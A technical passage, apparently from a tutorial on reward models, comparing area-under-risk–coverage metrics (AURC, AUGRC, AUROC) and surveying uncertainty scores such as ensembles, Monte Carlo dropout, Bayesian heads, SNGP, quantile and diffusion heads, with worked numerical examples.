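A partial area needs to be reported with its coverage range. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* reproduces an earlier study that reported the same AURC, 0.311, for a yes-or-no flag and a count of violations, both used to signal whether a chain of reasoning was sound. Both signals accepted the same 221 of 300 chains first, but the count also ordered the other 79, so areas over the full curve would generally differ. The reproduction notes that stopping at 73.7% coverage, beyond which the flag can't rank the remaining chains, would give identical figures.

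### Why one confident error weighs so much

Nearly all of score B's AURC comes from its first error. An error in position $t$ enters at step $t$ and stays until the end, adding $1/k$ to selective risk at each step $k$. Its total contributions are

$$\text{to AURC: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{to AUGRC: } \frac{n-t+1}{n^2}$$

With ten comparisons, an error in position 1 adds 0.293 to AURC, one in position 6 adds 0.065 and one in position 10 adds 0.01. B's error in position 1 therefore accounts for 90% of its AURC of 0.324. Errors in the same three positions add 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 to AUGRC.

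The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that with unlimited data, an error that enters at coverage $c$ has a weight of $-\ln c$ in AURC. The weight is 0.69 at 50% coverage, 2.3 at 10% and 4.6 at 1%, and it has no upper limit. The matching weight in AUGRC is $1-c$, which never exceeds 1. So an error at 1% coverage counts 6.6 times as much as one at 50% under AURC, and about twice as much under AUGRC.

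Small changes at the top of the ranking can therefore change AURC a lot. If B's first error swapped places with the correct decision in position 2, AURC would fall from 0.324 to 0.224, while AUGRC would fall from 0.13 to 0.12. If a reward model uses its margin as the uncertainty score, those two positions might have margins of 9 and 8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these correspond to preference probabilities of 99.99% and 99.97%, a difference that few people would design a system to rely on.

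In the example, the two areas also lead to opposite conclusions about whether score B is useful. A random order has an average AURC equal to the overall error rate, 0.300. Score B has an AURC of 0.324, which is worse than random, even though it puts two of the three errors at the end. Its AUGRC is 0.13, which is better than the 0.165 of a random order.

### How AUGRC relates to AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ordering alone. In this setting it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen error. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for a random one. Traub and colleagues showed that AUGRC depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

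$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

Counting pairs explains why. From the contribution formula above, $n^2 \cdot \text{AUGRC}$ adds up, for each error, the number of comparisons in its position or later. Each error counts itself, which gives $E$. Each pair of errors counts once, which gives $E(E-1)/2$. And each pair in which an error ranks above a correct decision counts once. With $D$ such misordered pairs,

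$$n^2\cdot\text{AUGRC} = D + \frac{E(E+1)}{2}$$

With score A, each of the three errors ranks above the two correct decisions in positions 9 and 10, so $D = 6$ and AUGRC is $(6+6)/100 = 0.12$. With score B, the first error ranks above all seven correct decisions and the other two errors rank below them, so $D = 7$ and AUGRC is 0.13.

There are $3 \times 7 = 21$ pairs of an error and a correct decision, so AUROC is $15/21 = 0.714$ for A and $14/21 = 0.667$ for B. The identity then gives $0.286 \times 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.105$ for A and 0.115 for B, each 0.015 below the step average. This discretisation gap arises because the identity treats the curve as continuous, whereas the step average uses the value at the end of each step. The gap equals $(1-\text{acc})/(2n)$, which is only 0.0001 for 1,000 comparisons and a 20% error rate. Joining the points of the generalized risk curve with straight lines,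 starting at the origin, removes it.

The second term of the identity, $\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2$, is the AUGRC of a perfect ordering and depends only on accuracy. Subtracting it from the AUGRC leaves AUROC on a different scale, which measures only ordering. Excess AURC was also meant to isolate ordering, but Traub and colleagues cite several papers showing that it still depends on accuracy.

### When every summary has to agree

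The choice between these summaries matters only if the curves cross. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that, for two models of equal accuracy, one model's ROC curve dominates the other's (is at least as good everywhere) exactly when its risk–coverage curve does. A ROC curve plots the share of correct decisions accepted against the share of errors accepted.

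This is because both plots show the same two counts. Two models with equal accuracy have the same total numbers of errors and correct decisions. If one has accepted fewer errors after $k$ comparisons, it has also accepted more correct decisions. Its point is therefore lower on the risk–coverage plot, and higher and further left on the ROC plot. In the example, the risk–coverage curves meet where each score has accepted one error and five correct decisions, and the ROC curves cross there too.

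If one score has no more errors than another at any coverage, it can't do worse on AURC, AUGRC, AUROC, accuracy at a fixed coverage or coverage at a fixed risk. Two scores applied to the same reward model have the same overall accuracy, so a team can plot both curves first and check whether they cross, since only then could the choice of metric change which score ranks higher.

If the curves cross, the areas under them still rank the scores, but the ranking depends on how each area weights the coverage levels. Score B has one more error than A at each of the first five steps. Score A has one more than B at steps 7 and 9, and two more at step 8. AUGRC weights these differences equally, and they total five for B and four for A, so A's area is lower by 0.01. AURC divides each difference by the number of comparisons accepted so far. This gives B's early error more weight, and A's area is lower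 by 0.178.

### The case for and against AURC

The argument for weighting confident errors heavily is that they are the hardest to avoid by abstaining. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, based a training reward for language models on AURC. They defend the weights by arguing that a high-confidence answer stays in the accepted set as the threshold tightens, while low-confidence ones drop out early. Someone who trains on only the most trusted tenth of a reward model's labels would still keep score B's worst mistake.

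AURC is also easy to interpret as the expected selective risk when every coverage level is equally likely. Selective risk is the chance that an accepted verdict is wrong, which is what matters to the verdict's recipient.

Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as a measure at a single threshold but object to averaging it over thresholds. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted comparisons, and the set of accepted comparisons changes with the threshold. To judge the whole system, they prefer generalized risk, the probability that an incoming comparison is both accepted and wrong. They also object that AURC can improve when a model gets worse. In a toy example with 20 predictions, one score had lower accuracy and lower AUROC than another but a better AURC, because it avoided a single confident error.

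They found the same problem on real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled pictures, they compared the abstention score from *Deep Gamblers* with a score based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with parts of it switched off at random. The *Deep Gamblers* model had higher accuracy and a better ordering, but its AURC was worse. Four very confident errors, out of 446, produced the first peaks in its selective risk curve. Among the 13 scores in the study, the *Deep Gamblers* score ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the dropout score ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

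The confident errors in that comparison were on ambiguous or wrongly labeled pictures. This is probably the most serious objection for reward models, whose reference labels are much noisier than those of CIFAR-10. With 1,000 comparisons, one wrong reference label in the top position adds about 0.0075 to AURC and 0.001 to AUGRC. For a reward model with a 20% error rate, these increases are 3.7% and 1% of the respective values for a random order. Ten such labels in the top ten positions would decide many comparisons between scores.

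Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*. They argue that AURC gives extremely large weights to the most confident cases, although the order among those cases usually means little. For training, they cap the weight above a chosen confidence level.

The choice of area also changes published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared the 13 scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. The comparison doesn't show which ranking serves users better.

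AUGRC also has a weakness, because it gives little weight to low coverage. For a random order, the first 20% of coverage makes up 20% of the AURC but only 4% of the AUGRC. Someone filtering training data down to the most trusted fifth would therefore learn very little from AUGRC about the part of the curve they plan to use. This doesn't matter for a team that sends a fifth of its comparisons to reviewers, because it will never operate at low coverage.

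On balance, AUGRC is the safer default for a first look at scores on noisy preference data, but neither area should settle the comparison when the curves cross. If AURC and AUGRC disagree, the errors made with the highest confidence are worth reading first. Reading 20 of them takes about three and a half hours at roughly ten minutes each, the pace of the careful graduate-level raters described earlier. The recheck should also include some high-confidence decisions that were counted as correct, because rechecking only the errors can only make the model look better.

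### Comparing reward models with different accuracy

So far, both uncertainty scores have come from the same reward model. When the reward models differ, the area under each curve depends on both how often the model is right and how well its uncertainty score picks out its mistakes.

AUROC doesn't address the first question, so it can rise when the reward model gets worse. If the model also got the comparison in position 10 wrong under score A, its accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%. But AUROC would rise from 0.714 to 0.875, because score A ranks the new error last, where an error should be. Excess AURC would also appear to improve, falling from 0.081 to 0.043. AURC and AUGRC would both get worse, as they should, rising to 0.156 and 0.13.

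Ding and colleagues ran this test on a real image classifier with 10,000 test cases by turning its most uncertain correct predictions into errors. With 300 extra errors, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%. AURC rose from 0.438% to 0.605%, correctly indicating worse performance. They tested AUROC, AURC and the area under the precision–recall curve, and concluded that only AURC is reliable when the underlying models differ. AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues later proposed, also passes the test because an extra error always increases it.

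Areas that pass that test can still mislead, because higher accuracy can hide a useless uncertainty score. Suppose reward model P is right 85% of the time and its uncertainty score is no better than chance. Its selective risk is 15% at every coverage. Reward model Q is right only 75% of the time, but its score picks out a fifth of the comparisons, and Q errs on only 5% of those. The order is random within that fifth and within the remaining comparisons. P has the better AURC, 0.150 against 0.170, and the better AUGRC, 0.075 against 0.105. But a team that can tolerate only 5% errors can use Q on 20% of its comparisons and can't use P at all.

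Rodriguez and Rohrbach report a case like this. They trained models on HotpotQA and tested them on six other sets of questions. The method BC-Beta had an AURC of 30.5%, better than the 33.2% of their own method, CARE. But at 5% risk, BC-Beta could answer 14.8% of the questions and CARE could answer 23.6%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute BC-Beta's lower AURC to its higher accuracy, 63.4% against 58.0%.

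They also adapted Luo and colleagues' AURC-based training reward to their setup. On the mathematics questions, the resulting model had an AURC of 21.7%, against 12.5% for CARE, and no coverage at 5% risk. Because a competitor adapted the method, this isn't strong evidence against the original, but it suggests that training on AURC doesn't guarantee usable coverage at a strict risk limit.

When reward models differ in accuracy, an evaluator should report both accuracy and AUROC, then compare the curves at the intended coverage or risk limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, similarly reports AURC relative to that of a random order, along with coverage at a range of target risks.

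The problem can arise unexpectedly within a single project. Averaging an ensemble's predictions changes some of the choices as well as the uncertainty scores, so the ensemble and one of its members are different reward models with different accuracies. The evaluator can isolate the effect of the ensemble's uncertainty score by applying it to the single model's choices.

### Estimating AURC from a limited test set

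An AURC computed on 1,000 comparisons estimates the AURC over the whole population they came from. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues showed that the usual estimate is generally biased but converges on the population value as the number of comparisons, $n$, grows, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$.

The uncertainty is concentrated at the top of the ranking. For a comparison more trusted than a fraction $\beta$ of the others, the expected squared error in its estimated weight is about

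$$\frac{\beta}{n(1-\beta)+1}$$

With 1,000 comparisons, that is about 0.001 for an error in the middle of the ranking, whose true weight is 0.69. For an error at $\beta = 0.999$, it is about 0.5, so the estimated weight is typically off by 0.7 from a true value of 6.9. A small test set therefore gives the least accurate we
estimates for the errors that matter most to AURC.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues also tested the SELE score, a simpler quantity that earlier researchers had proposed as a stand-in for AURC. They found that it was consistently too low and didn't converge on AURC as the sample grew. The SELE score has the same formula as the step average for AUGRC, so converting one area into the other is unreliable. The earlier researchers had also claimed that doubling the SELE score gives an upper limit on AURC, but Zhou et al. disproved this with five data points. Score B is another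 counterexample, because doubling its SELE score of 0.13 gives 0.26, which is below its AURC of 0.324.

Pooling results from several reward models to get a larger sample can give a misleading AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* split its data into five parts and trained five models, each with its own confidence scaling. It notes that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five AURCs. The risk is especially high for reward models because nothing fixes the scale of their rewards across training runs, so a margin of 2 might be large in one run and small in another. It is safer to draw one curve for each run and average the results.

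### Intervals for the difference between two curves

To decide whether one score really beats another, an evaluator needs an interval for the difference between them. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap doesn't settle the question, because both scores are tested on the same comparisons and share much of their sampling error.

Suppose scores A and B each accept 800 of 1,000 comparisons. They have 700 of these in common, and the reward model gets 70 of the 700 wrong. Each score also accepts 100 that the other withholds, and the reward model gets 30 of A's wrong and 15 of B's. Selective risk is therefore 12.5% with A and 10.6% with B, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. Treating the two figures as coming from separate test sets gives a 95% interval of about −1.3 to 5.0 points for the difference. But the 70 shared errors cancel out, so only the other 45 affect the difference.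 A paired analysis accounts for this and narrows the interval to about 0.2 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero.

That calculation assumes independent comparisons and fixed accepted sets. The paired bootstrap described earlier needs neither assumption. It resamples whole prompts and uses the same resample for both scores. For each resample, the evaluator re-sorts the comparisons by each score and records the difference in selective risk at the planned coverage and, if relevant, the difference in AUGRC.

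Bootstrap intervals for AURC are often wide, for the reason already given. Any single prompt is missing from about 37% of resamples. With the ten comparisons, 35% of resamples would omit B's first error, and in nearly all of those B's curve would start at zero. If an interval depends on whether one comparison is included, that comparison is worth inspecting.

Traub and colleagues instead drew 500 bootstrap resamples, ranked the 13 scores within each one, and ran a significance test on the ranks. They note that a score could have a worse average rank than its neighbour and still be significantly better by the test. A more general problem is that an evaluator can generate as many resamples as they like, and a test that treats each one as a new observation will eventually find even a trivial difference significant. An interval for the difference stabilises as the number of resamples grows, and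 its width reflects the size of the test set.

The bootstrap interval for selective risk is valid for a coverage chosen in advance, but an evaluator who scans the whole plot for places where one score beats the other will find some by luck. To cover the entire curve, they can measure how far each resample's difference between the scores is from the original difference at every coverage, divide by the standard error at that coverage, and record the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maximums then replaces the usual 1.96 in the interval at every coverage. This band is wider, and it is best to leave out the lowest coverages, where the estimate depends on a handful of comparisons.

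## Uncertainty scores a reward model can supply

The absolute margin comes free with the predictor. As an uncertainty score, it is

$$u_{\text{margin}} = -\,|r(x,y) - r(x,y')|$$

The margin needs no extra training, so it is the baseline for every other score. A more elaborate score is worth the extra work only if it gives a better risk–coverage curve than the margin on the same decisions.

A margin near zero means that the model predicts people would split about evenly. If they do, the uncertainty is aleatoric. A model that has learned little about a topic may also produce small margins, so the score mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* notes that margin-based methods measure uncertainty about the preference without modelling uncertainty about the reward itself. This matters most on unfamiliar material, because the training loss constrains margins only on the training pairs.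 For example, a reward model that has learned to favour long answers can give a long answer a large margin even in a language that was rare in its training data.

Most of the alternatives try to fix this by attaching a spread to each reward, but that spread can be badly misleading.

### Why the spread of single rewards misleads

Adding the same amount to every reward for a given prompt does not change the margins between responses, so it does not change the predicted preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write these rewards as $r(x,y) + C(x)$, where $C(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. All of them fit the preference data equally well, so two training runs can settle on different values of $C(x)$, and no amount of preference data would show which is right.

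Suppose an ensemble of three reward models scores one pair of responses:

| Member | Reward for $y$ | Reward for $y'$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 2.00 | 2.05 | 0.10 |

All three members prefer $y$ by nearly the same amount, even though each response's reward has a standard deviation of about 2, which on its own would suggest severe uncertainty. Almost all of that spread comes from differences in how high the members score both responses to this prompt, which don't affect which response they prefer.

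The variance of a difference has a covariance term, which measures how far the two rewards rise and fall together across the members:

$$\text{Var}(r - r') = \text{Var}(r) + \text{Var}(r') - 2\,\text{Cov}(r, r')$$

In this example, the variance of the difference is $4.00 + 4.21 - 2 \times 4.10 = 0.01$, and its square root is the 0.1 in the table. Leaving out the covariance gives $\sqrt{8.21} \approx 2.9$, nearly 29 times too large.

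An interval around each reward leads to the same mistake. *RewardUQ* uses $r \pm \beta u$, where $r$ is the members' average reward, $u$ is their standard deviation and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. It classes a comparison as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. With $\beta = 1$, the intervals in the example run from 1.00 to 5.00 and from 0.15 to 4.25, so the comparison is classed as unconfident. *RewardUQ* also uses the smallest and largest margins that the intervals allow to bound the preference probability, which gives 4% and 99% here, although the members' probabilities only run from 67% to 71%.

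The remedy in *RewardUQ* is to centre the rewards. During ensemble training, it adds a penalty for each training pair,

$$\gamma\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The penalty pushes the two rewards to sum to zero without restricting the margin. If it worked perfectly in the example, the members would give rewards of ±0.40, ±0.45 and ±0.35. Each response's standard deviation would be 0.05, the two would add up to the margin's 0.1, and the intervals would no longer overlap. Eisenstein and colleagues had introduced the penalty for a related reason. They wanted to take the median or minimum reward across members, which is meaningless if each member has its own level.

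Centring is only approximate on new prompts, because the penalty applies during training. Computing each member's margin and then taking the standard deviation of the margins is simpler and safer, because $C(x)$ cancels within each member.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Those scores can't show how much the models disagree about preferences, because some of the variation could come from some models scoring every answer to that prompt higher than others do, which doesn't affect which answer they prefer. The paper's mathematical model also assumes that the errors in different responses' rewards are independent, which sets the covariance between those errors to zero.

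Xu and colleagues go further and argue that uncertainty about single rewards isn't a well-posed problem when the data are preferences, since even infinite data wouldn't determine $C(x)$. They use a model that reads both responses together. Their argument is sound for single rewards, but it doesn't rule out ordinary reward models, because the margins are well defined and an ensemble can supply a spread for them.

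Reward models trained on ratings of individual responses have a fixed scale, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, so they avoid the problem of $C(x)$. But raters can cause a similar problem, since a strict rater and a lenient one can rate each response differently and still agree on which is better.

### Ensembles of models, adapters and heads

An ensemble with $K$ members and margins $m_1, \dots, m_K$ supplies the score

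$$u_{\text{ens}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(m_k - \bar m)^2}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average margin. The members can be complete models or can share most of their network.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built an ensemble in which each member was a complete model. They gave each member a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network. To make the members differ more, they randomly weighted each comparison 2 or 0 for each member, so each trained on a different half of the data. An ensemble of $K$ such models takes about $K$ times the training, memory and computation of one reward model.

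Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for training and storage. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that modify them, so a developer stores one large model and $K$ small adapters. But the adapters change the network's internal layers, so scoring a response with all $K$ ensemble members still takes $K$ forward passes.

The version that needs the least compute runs a fixed language model once to get an embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt and response. Each of $K$ small networks, called heads, then turns the embedding into a reward. Heads trained on the same embeddings and labels could easily end up nearly identical, so *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head's parameters close to their random starting values. Where the training data constrain the reward only weakly, the heads keep more of their initial differences. The spread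 of their rewards therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty and can't be read as a probability without further calibration.

Gleave and Irving measured the spread of the members' preference probabilities instead of their margins, which also removes $C(x)$ but can order comparisons differently. Members with margins of 4, 6 and 8 have a standard deviation of 2 in margins but only 0.01 in probabilities, because all three are nearly certain. Members with margins of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.5 in margins and 0.12 in probabilities. Probabilities are probably the better choice here for finding wrong verdicts, since only the first group agrees on the winner.

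### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble can distinguish a question on which people are split from one on which the model lacks knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating these two kinds of uncertainty together, contrasts members that all favour no option with members that are each confident in a different one. Suppose ten members each give $y$ a 50% chance of being preferred in one comparison, while in another, five give it 99% and five give it 1%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the members disagree only in the second.

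*RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition, which measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(Y;\theta \mid X)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y \mid X,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Here $X$ is the comparison, $Y$ is the verdict and $\theta$ stands for the members' parameters. The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the members' own predictions, and the epistemic term is the total minus that average. When all ten members give 50%, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. When five give 99% and five give 1%, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits are epistemic.

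These labels depend on what the developer assumes. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) considers someone who will deploy one of several candidate models but doesn't know which is best. The candidates' disagreement is then epistemic. If the same person instead deploys the average of all the candidates, they no longer have to choose a model, and the disagreement becomes part of the average model's entropy, although its numerical value is the same. A quantity labeled epistemic in a paper therefore may not shrink with more data.

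### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout runs one model several times, each time with different parts switched off, and treats the runs as members of an ensemble. The uncertainty score is again the standard deviation of their margins.

The version in *RewardUQ* has no separate reward output. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fine-tunes a language model on preferences and derives a reward from how much more likely a response has become:

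$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

Here, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\lambda$ is a constant. $Z(x)$ would be very hard to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the margin.

Because the dropout is just before the final layer, an implementation can run the rest of the network once and repeat only that layer, although it also has to run the original model. Each repetition needs to use the same dropout mask for both responses. Separate masks would make the two rewards vary independently, which would remove their covariance and make the margin look less certain than it is.

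### A Bayesian linear head

A linear head computes the reward as $\theta^\top z$, a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding $z$. A Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$. *RewardUQ* starts from a normal distribution centred on zero, finds the most probable weights given the training data, and approximates the distribution around them by another normal distribution with a matching curvature. This is the Laplace approximation. The curvature matrix is

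$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in training pair $i$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the initial distribution. The weight $w_i$ is largest for close calls, at 0.25 for a margin of 0 and about 0.045 for a margin of 3.

For a new comparison, the standard deviation of the margin is

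$$u_{\text{Bayes}} = \sqrt{(z - z')^\top H^{-1} (z - z')}$$

This score grows when the two responses differ in a way that few training pairs did, so it mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty. It requires one extra calculation over the training embeddings. Scoring then takes one pass per response and a small matrix product.

The framework computes $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$ for each response separately, which brings back the earlier problem. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding depends only on the prompt and the second only on the response. Every training difference is zero in the first coordinate, so the data never reduce the uncertainty about its weight. With $\lambda = 1$, 100 training pairs that each differ by 1 in the second coordinate, and all weights $w_i$ set to 1, two new responses to the same prompt with embeddings $(3, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$ each have a standard deviation of about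 3, but the standard deviation of their margin is about 0.1. Real embeddings don't separate this neatly, but any part that all responses to a prompt share behaves the same way.

*RewardUQ* also sets all the weights $w_i$ to 1, following earlier work, so that $H$ can be updated with little compute as new comparisons arrive. This overweights a comparison with a margin near 0 by a factor of 4 and one with a margin of 3 by a factor of about 22. As a result, the spread is too small, and different comparisons can look most uncertain.

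### Heads that predict a variance

A reward model can also have a second output for how much the reward varies. The image reward model described at the start, whose predicted variance picked out about three quarters of the errors, works in this way. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sets out a Gaussian version, in which the value of a response follows a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. If the two values are independent,

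$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - r'}{\sqrt{s^2 + s'^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 1, the probability is 92% if both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% if both are 2. Training fits both outputs to the recorded choices, and scoring still takes one pass per response. The natural uncertainty score is $\sqrt{s^2 + s'^2}$, or the closeness of the probability to 50% if the developer wants to include the margin.

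Preference pairs don't fix the scale of the standard deviation $s$, because doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A standard deviation of 2 in one training run might mean the same as 4 in another, so a threshold on $s$ set for one run can't be reused for the other.

The predicted variance is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which here is how much people's judgments differ. The model learns to predict this variance from its training data, so the prediction can be wrong on unfamiliar material, just as the reward can. An ensemble of such models would estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the average predicted variance and epistemic uncertainty from the spread of the predicted margins.

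*RewardUQ* instead treats the underlying reward as a fixed number and any uncertainty about it as epistemic, because the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for people choosing inconsistently. On that view, adding normal noise to the rewards only flattens the logistic curve, pulling every probability towards 50%.

### The SNGP preference model

The spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP) measures how far a comparison is from the training data. Xu and colleagues apply it to a pairwise reward model, which reads the prompt and both responses as one text and predicts a margin directly. The model does not compute a separate reward for each response, so it has no $C(x)$.

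1. The language model turns the whole text into a vector $h$. During training, spectral normalization limits how much certain layers can stretch distances, so that unusual inputs are more likely to keep unusual vectors.
2. A fixed random transformation turns $h$ into a longer list of features, $\phi(h)$. A weighted sum of these features gives the unadjusted margin, $g$. This approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its training examples.
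3. After training, one extra pass through the training data computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, much like the inverse of $H$ in the Bayesian linear head.
4. For a new comparison, the model computes

$$u_{\text{SNGP}} = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi(h)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(h)}$$

and reports $g/u$ as the margin. The score is close to 1 near the training data and rises with distance. It eventually levels off because the features have a bounded size, whereas the spread from a Bayesian linear head keeps growing with the difference between the embeddings.

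Xu and colleagues treat $g$ as the aleatoric signal and $u$ as the epistemic one, and they send comparisons with a high $u$ to a stronger language model. A developer could instead rank comparisons by $|g/u|$ and withhold the lowest-ranked, which would include close calls as well as unfamiliar comparisons.

A pairwise reward model needs one pass per comparison, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of responses. For eight responses, an ordinary reward model needs eight passes, while a pairwise one needs 28, or 56 if it processes each pair in both orders.

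### Quantile heads and conformal intervals

A quantile head predicts several quantiles of a response's reward distribution, such as the values below which 10%, 20% and 30% of rewards would fall. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one with the pinball loss, which penalises underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, predicting 1 point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and predicting 1 point too high adds 0.1, so the best prediction is the value that 90% of rewards fall below.

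With 11 quantiles at levels from 0% to 100%, there are ten neighbouring intervals, each of which should contain about 10% of the probability. A conformal procedure then uses separate calibration data to work out how many of them are needed:

1. For each calibration response, find the narrowest run of one interval, then the narrowest run of two, and so on, until the run contains the response's actual reward. Record how many intervals that took.
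2. To cover 90% of rewards with 1,000 calibration responses, sort these counts and take the 901st smallest, $\hat m$.
3. For a new response, find the narrowest run of $\hat m$ intervals.

The uncertainty score for the response is half the width of that run. It takes one pass to compute and reflects how widely people's ratings vary, which is mostly aleatoric uncertainty.

The theory guarantees that at least 90% of rewards fall inside their intervals on average, provided the new responses are exchangeable with the calibration responses. Pan and colleagues designed the method for reinforcement learning, where the guarantee doesn't strictly hold because the language model keeps changing and its responses drift away from the calibration data.

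Their stronger result, that the intervals are reliable for each kind of response and not just on average, also requires every reward distribution to have a single peak, but human ratings often have more than one. Wang and colleagues found separate clusters of helpfulness ratings for 28.2% of the examples in HelpSteer2.

The method also needs numerical rewards as training labels, so preference pairs alone aren't enough. Even a perfectly reliable interval describes only one response's reward, so two wide intervals can overlap when nearly every rater prefers the same response, as with the strict and lenient raters above.

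### Samples from a diffusion head

Wang and colleagues sample rewards with a diffusion head, which doesn't assume any particular shape for the reward distribution. The head starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a fixed language model's embedding, until a reward is left. Repeating this from different noise produces a set of rewards that can form one cluster or several.

With ratings, the head trains on the numbers directly. Preference pairs have no numbers, so the researchers assign targets of +0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the rejected one, and add a Bradley–Terry loss. Centring the targets on zero prevents them from shifting between prompts.

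If $p$ is the estimated probability that a sampled reward for $y$ exceeds one for $y'$, the uncertainty score is

$$u_{\text{diff}} = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

The score is 1 when each response wins half the draws and 0 when the same response wins every draw. If $y$ wins 24 of 32 draws, $p$ is 0.75 and the score is 0.5. Swapping the responses changes $p$ to $1-p$ but leaves the score unchanged, so computing it doesn't require knowing which response people preferred.

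Matching the two responses' 32 samples one to one allows only 17 different scores, which would create many ties. Comparing every sample for one response with every sample for the other gives 1,024 pairs and a much finer ranking, with almost no extra computation. Sampling takes 32 ten-step runs of the small head per response, but the language model needs to run only once per response.

The score seems to capture aleatoric uncertainty, since the samples form separate clusters more often where raters disagree. Nothing in the training makes the samples spread out on unfamiliar prompts.

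The table below compares the costs, assuming a separate pass through the language model for each response except where stated.

| Score | Extra training | Cost of scoring one comparison | Mainly captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute margin | None | 2 passes | A mixture |
| Ensemble of $K$ heads | $K$ small heads | 2 passes and $K$ heads | Epistemic |
| Ensemble of $K$ LoRA adapters | $K$ adapters | $2K$ passes | Epistemic |
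| Monte Carlo dropout with DPO | Fine-tuning with dropout | 4 passes and repeated final layers | Epistemic |
| Bayesian linear head | A linear head and one matrix | 2 passes and a matrix product | Epistemic |
| Mean–variance head | A second output | 2 passes | Aleatoric |
| SNGP | A pairwise model and an extra epoch | 1 longer pass, or 2 for both orders | Epistemic |
| Quantile head | Several outputs and calibration, using ratings | 2 passes | Aleatoric |
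| Diffusion head | A small diffusion network | 2 passes and 64 sampling runs | Aleatoric |

### Which comparisons each rule withholds

A developer can turn these scores into several rules for withholding judgment. Suppose three ensemble members score four comparisons. Four possible rules are to withhold judgment if the average margin is below 0.5, if the uncentred reward intervals overlap (with $\beta = 1$), if the members disagree on the winner, or if the comparison is far from the training data.

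| Comparison | Members' rewards | Small margin | Overlapping intervals | Split verdict | Far from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call on a familiar topic | (1.00, 0.80), (1.05, 0.85), (0.95, 0.75) | Withhold | Decide | Decide | Decide |
| Familiar topic, different reward levels | (1.0, 0.2), (3.0, 2.1), (5.0, 4.3) | Decide | Withhold | Decide | Decide |
| Familiar topic, real disagreement | (2.0, −1.0), (1.5, −1.0), (−0.5, 1.0) | Decide | Withhold | Withhold | Decide |
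| Unfamiliar topic, same large margin | (2.0, −1.0), (2.1, −1.1), (1.9, −0.9) | Decide | Decide | Decide | Withhold |

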